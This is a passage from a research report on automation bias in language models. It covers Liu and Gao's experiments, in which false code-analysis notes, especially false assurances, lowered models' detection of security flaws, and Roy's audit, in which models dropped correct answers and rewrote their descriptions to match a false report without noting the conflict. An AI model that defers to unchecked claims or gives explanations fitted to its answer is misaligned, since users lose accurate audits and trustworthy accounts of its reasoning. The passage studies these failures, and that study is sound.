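Liu and Gao (2026) did find a difference in *Trusting the Tool*. They gave language models functions from real software, some with a security flaw and some with the flaw repaired, along with notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes were false. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm stated that a check in the repaired code was missing. The models could refute either by reading the function.

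False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one of the first four models and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven models tested later. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 models. The table uses counts for three of the first four models and compares the false notes with true notes about the same lines of code.

| Model | Right answers lost to false assurances | Net change in flaws found | Right answers lost to false alarms | Net change in repaired code cleared |
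|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 10 of 62 (16%) | −11 points | 0 of 45 | +12 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 3 of 72 (4%) | +4 points | 3 of 25 (12%) | +18 points |
| Qwen Plus | 6 of 73 (8%) | −1 point | 5 of 21 (24%) | +7 points |

DeepSeek Chat shows the asymmetry clearly. The other two models abandoned a larger share of their right answers after false alarms, but false alarms also led them to correct even more wrong answers. The asymmetry therefore concerns the overall balance of verdicts, and a model may still abandon a correct answer after a false alarm.

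Both kinds of false note are wrong prompts, even though a false assurance results in a missed flaw. The condition closest to a silent failure is the one in which the notes were true but concerned other parts of the function. In that condition, the two models tested stayed within one point of their accuracy without notes. They already missed 55% and 22% of the flaws without notes, and the tool's silence did not noticeably add to these misses.

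In a small preliminary test, Liu and Gao got a different result when they presented the notes as a checklist to work through. DeepSeek Chat judged both versions of a function correctly in only five or six of 30 pairs, compared with ten without notes. It classified more functions as safe after working through the listed items. An incomplete checklist may cause omissions if its user assumes that completing it completes the task.

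### What an agent's errors can show about causes

These models had the code and the notes in front of them together, much as Skitka's students had the computer's report and the gauges on one page. Never opening the gauge could explain many human errors, but it can't explain the models' errors. The models may still have failed to use the information they had. DeepSeek Chat disputed 80% of false alarms in its written audit answers but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could therefore refute most false assurances but usually didn't do so during an audit.

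Liu and Gao call this a failure to look, but in this report's terms it is closer to looking without processing. Printing the contradicting line of code beside a false assurance did not help. Checking the claims in a separate step and showing the model which ones had failed raised its detection of flaws from 54% to 66% in a test on new functions. A second model gained only six percentage points, which could be due to chance. False assurances may also be harder to refute than false alarms, because the model has to establish that a check is missing rather than find one. DeepSeek Chat refuted every false alarm in 48 of 57 repaired functions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the 57 flawed ones.

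An agent's own explanations are poor evidence about what happened. In Roy's audit, agents that gave up a correct answer almost never mentioned the conflict. Opus 5 first described a normal, domed diaphragm in one image, but after the false radiology report, it described the dome as lost and agreed with the report. This resembles the pilots' phantom memory, but a language model can produce a description to fit an answer without anything like a pilot's mistaken memory of a gauge.

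Similar errors in people and language models don't imply similar causes. A language model doesn't have to look away from the evidence to perform a tracking task, and its training may have rewarded agreement with whatever a user states. An advantage of experiments on models is that researchers can present the same case to the same model with and without the wrong advice, and the model carries no memory from one run to the next. These experiments have so far shown that a system can accept all-clears more readily than alarms even when nothing limits its access to the evidence, so the same pattern in people wouldn't by itself prove that they failed to look.
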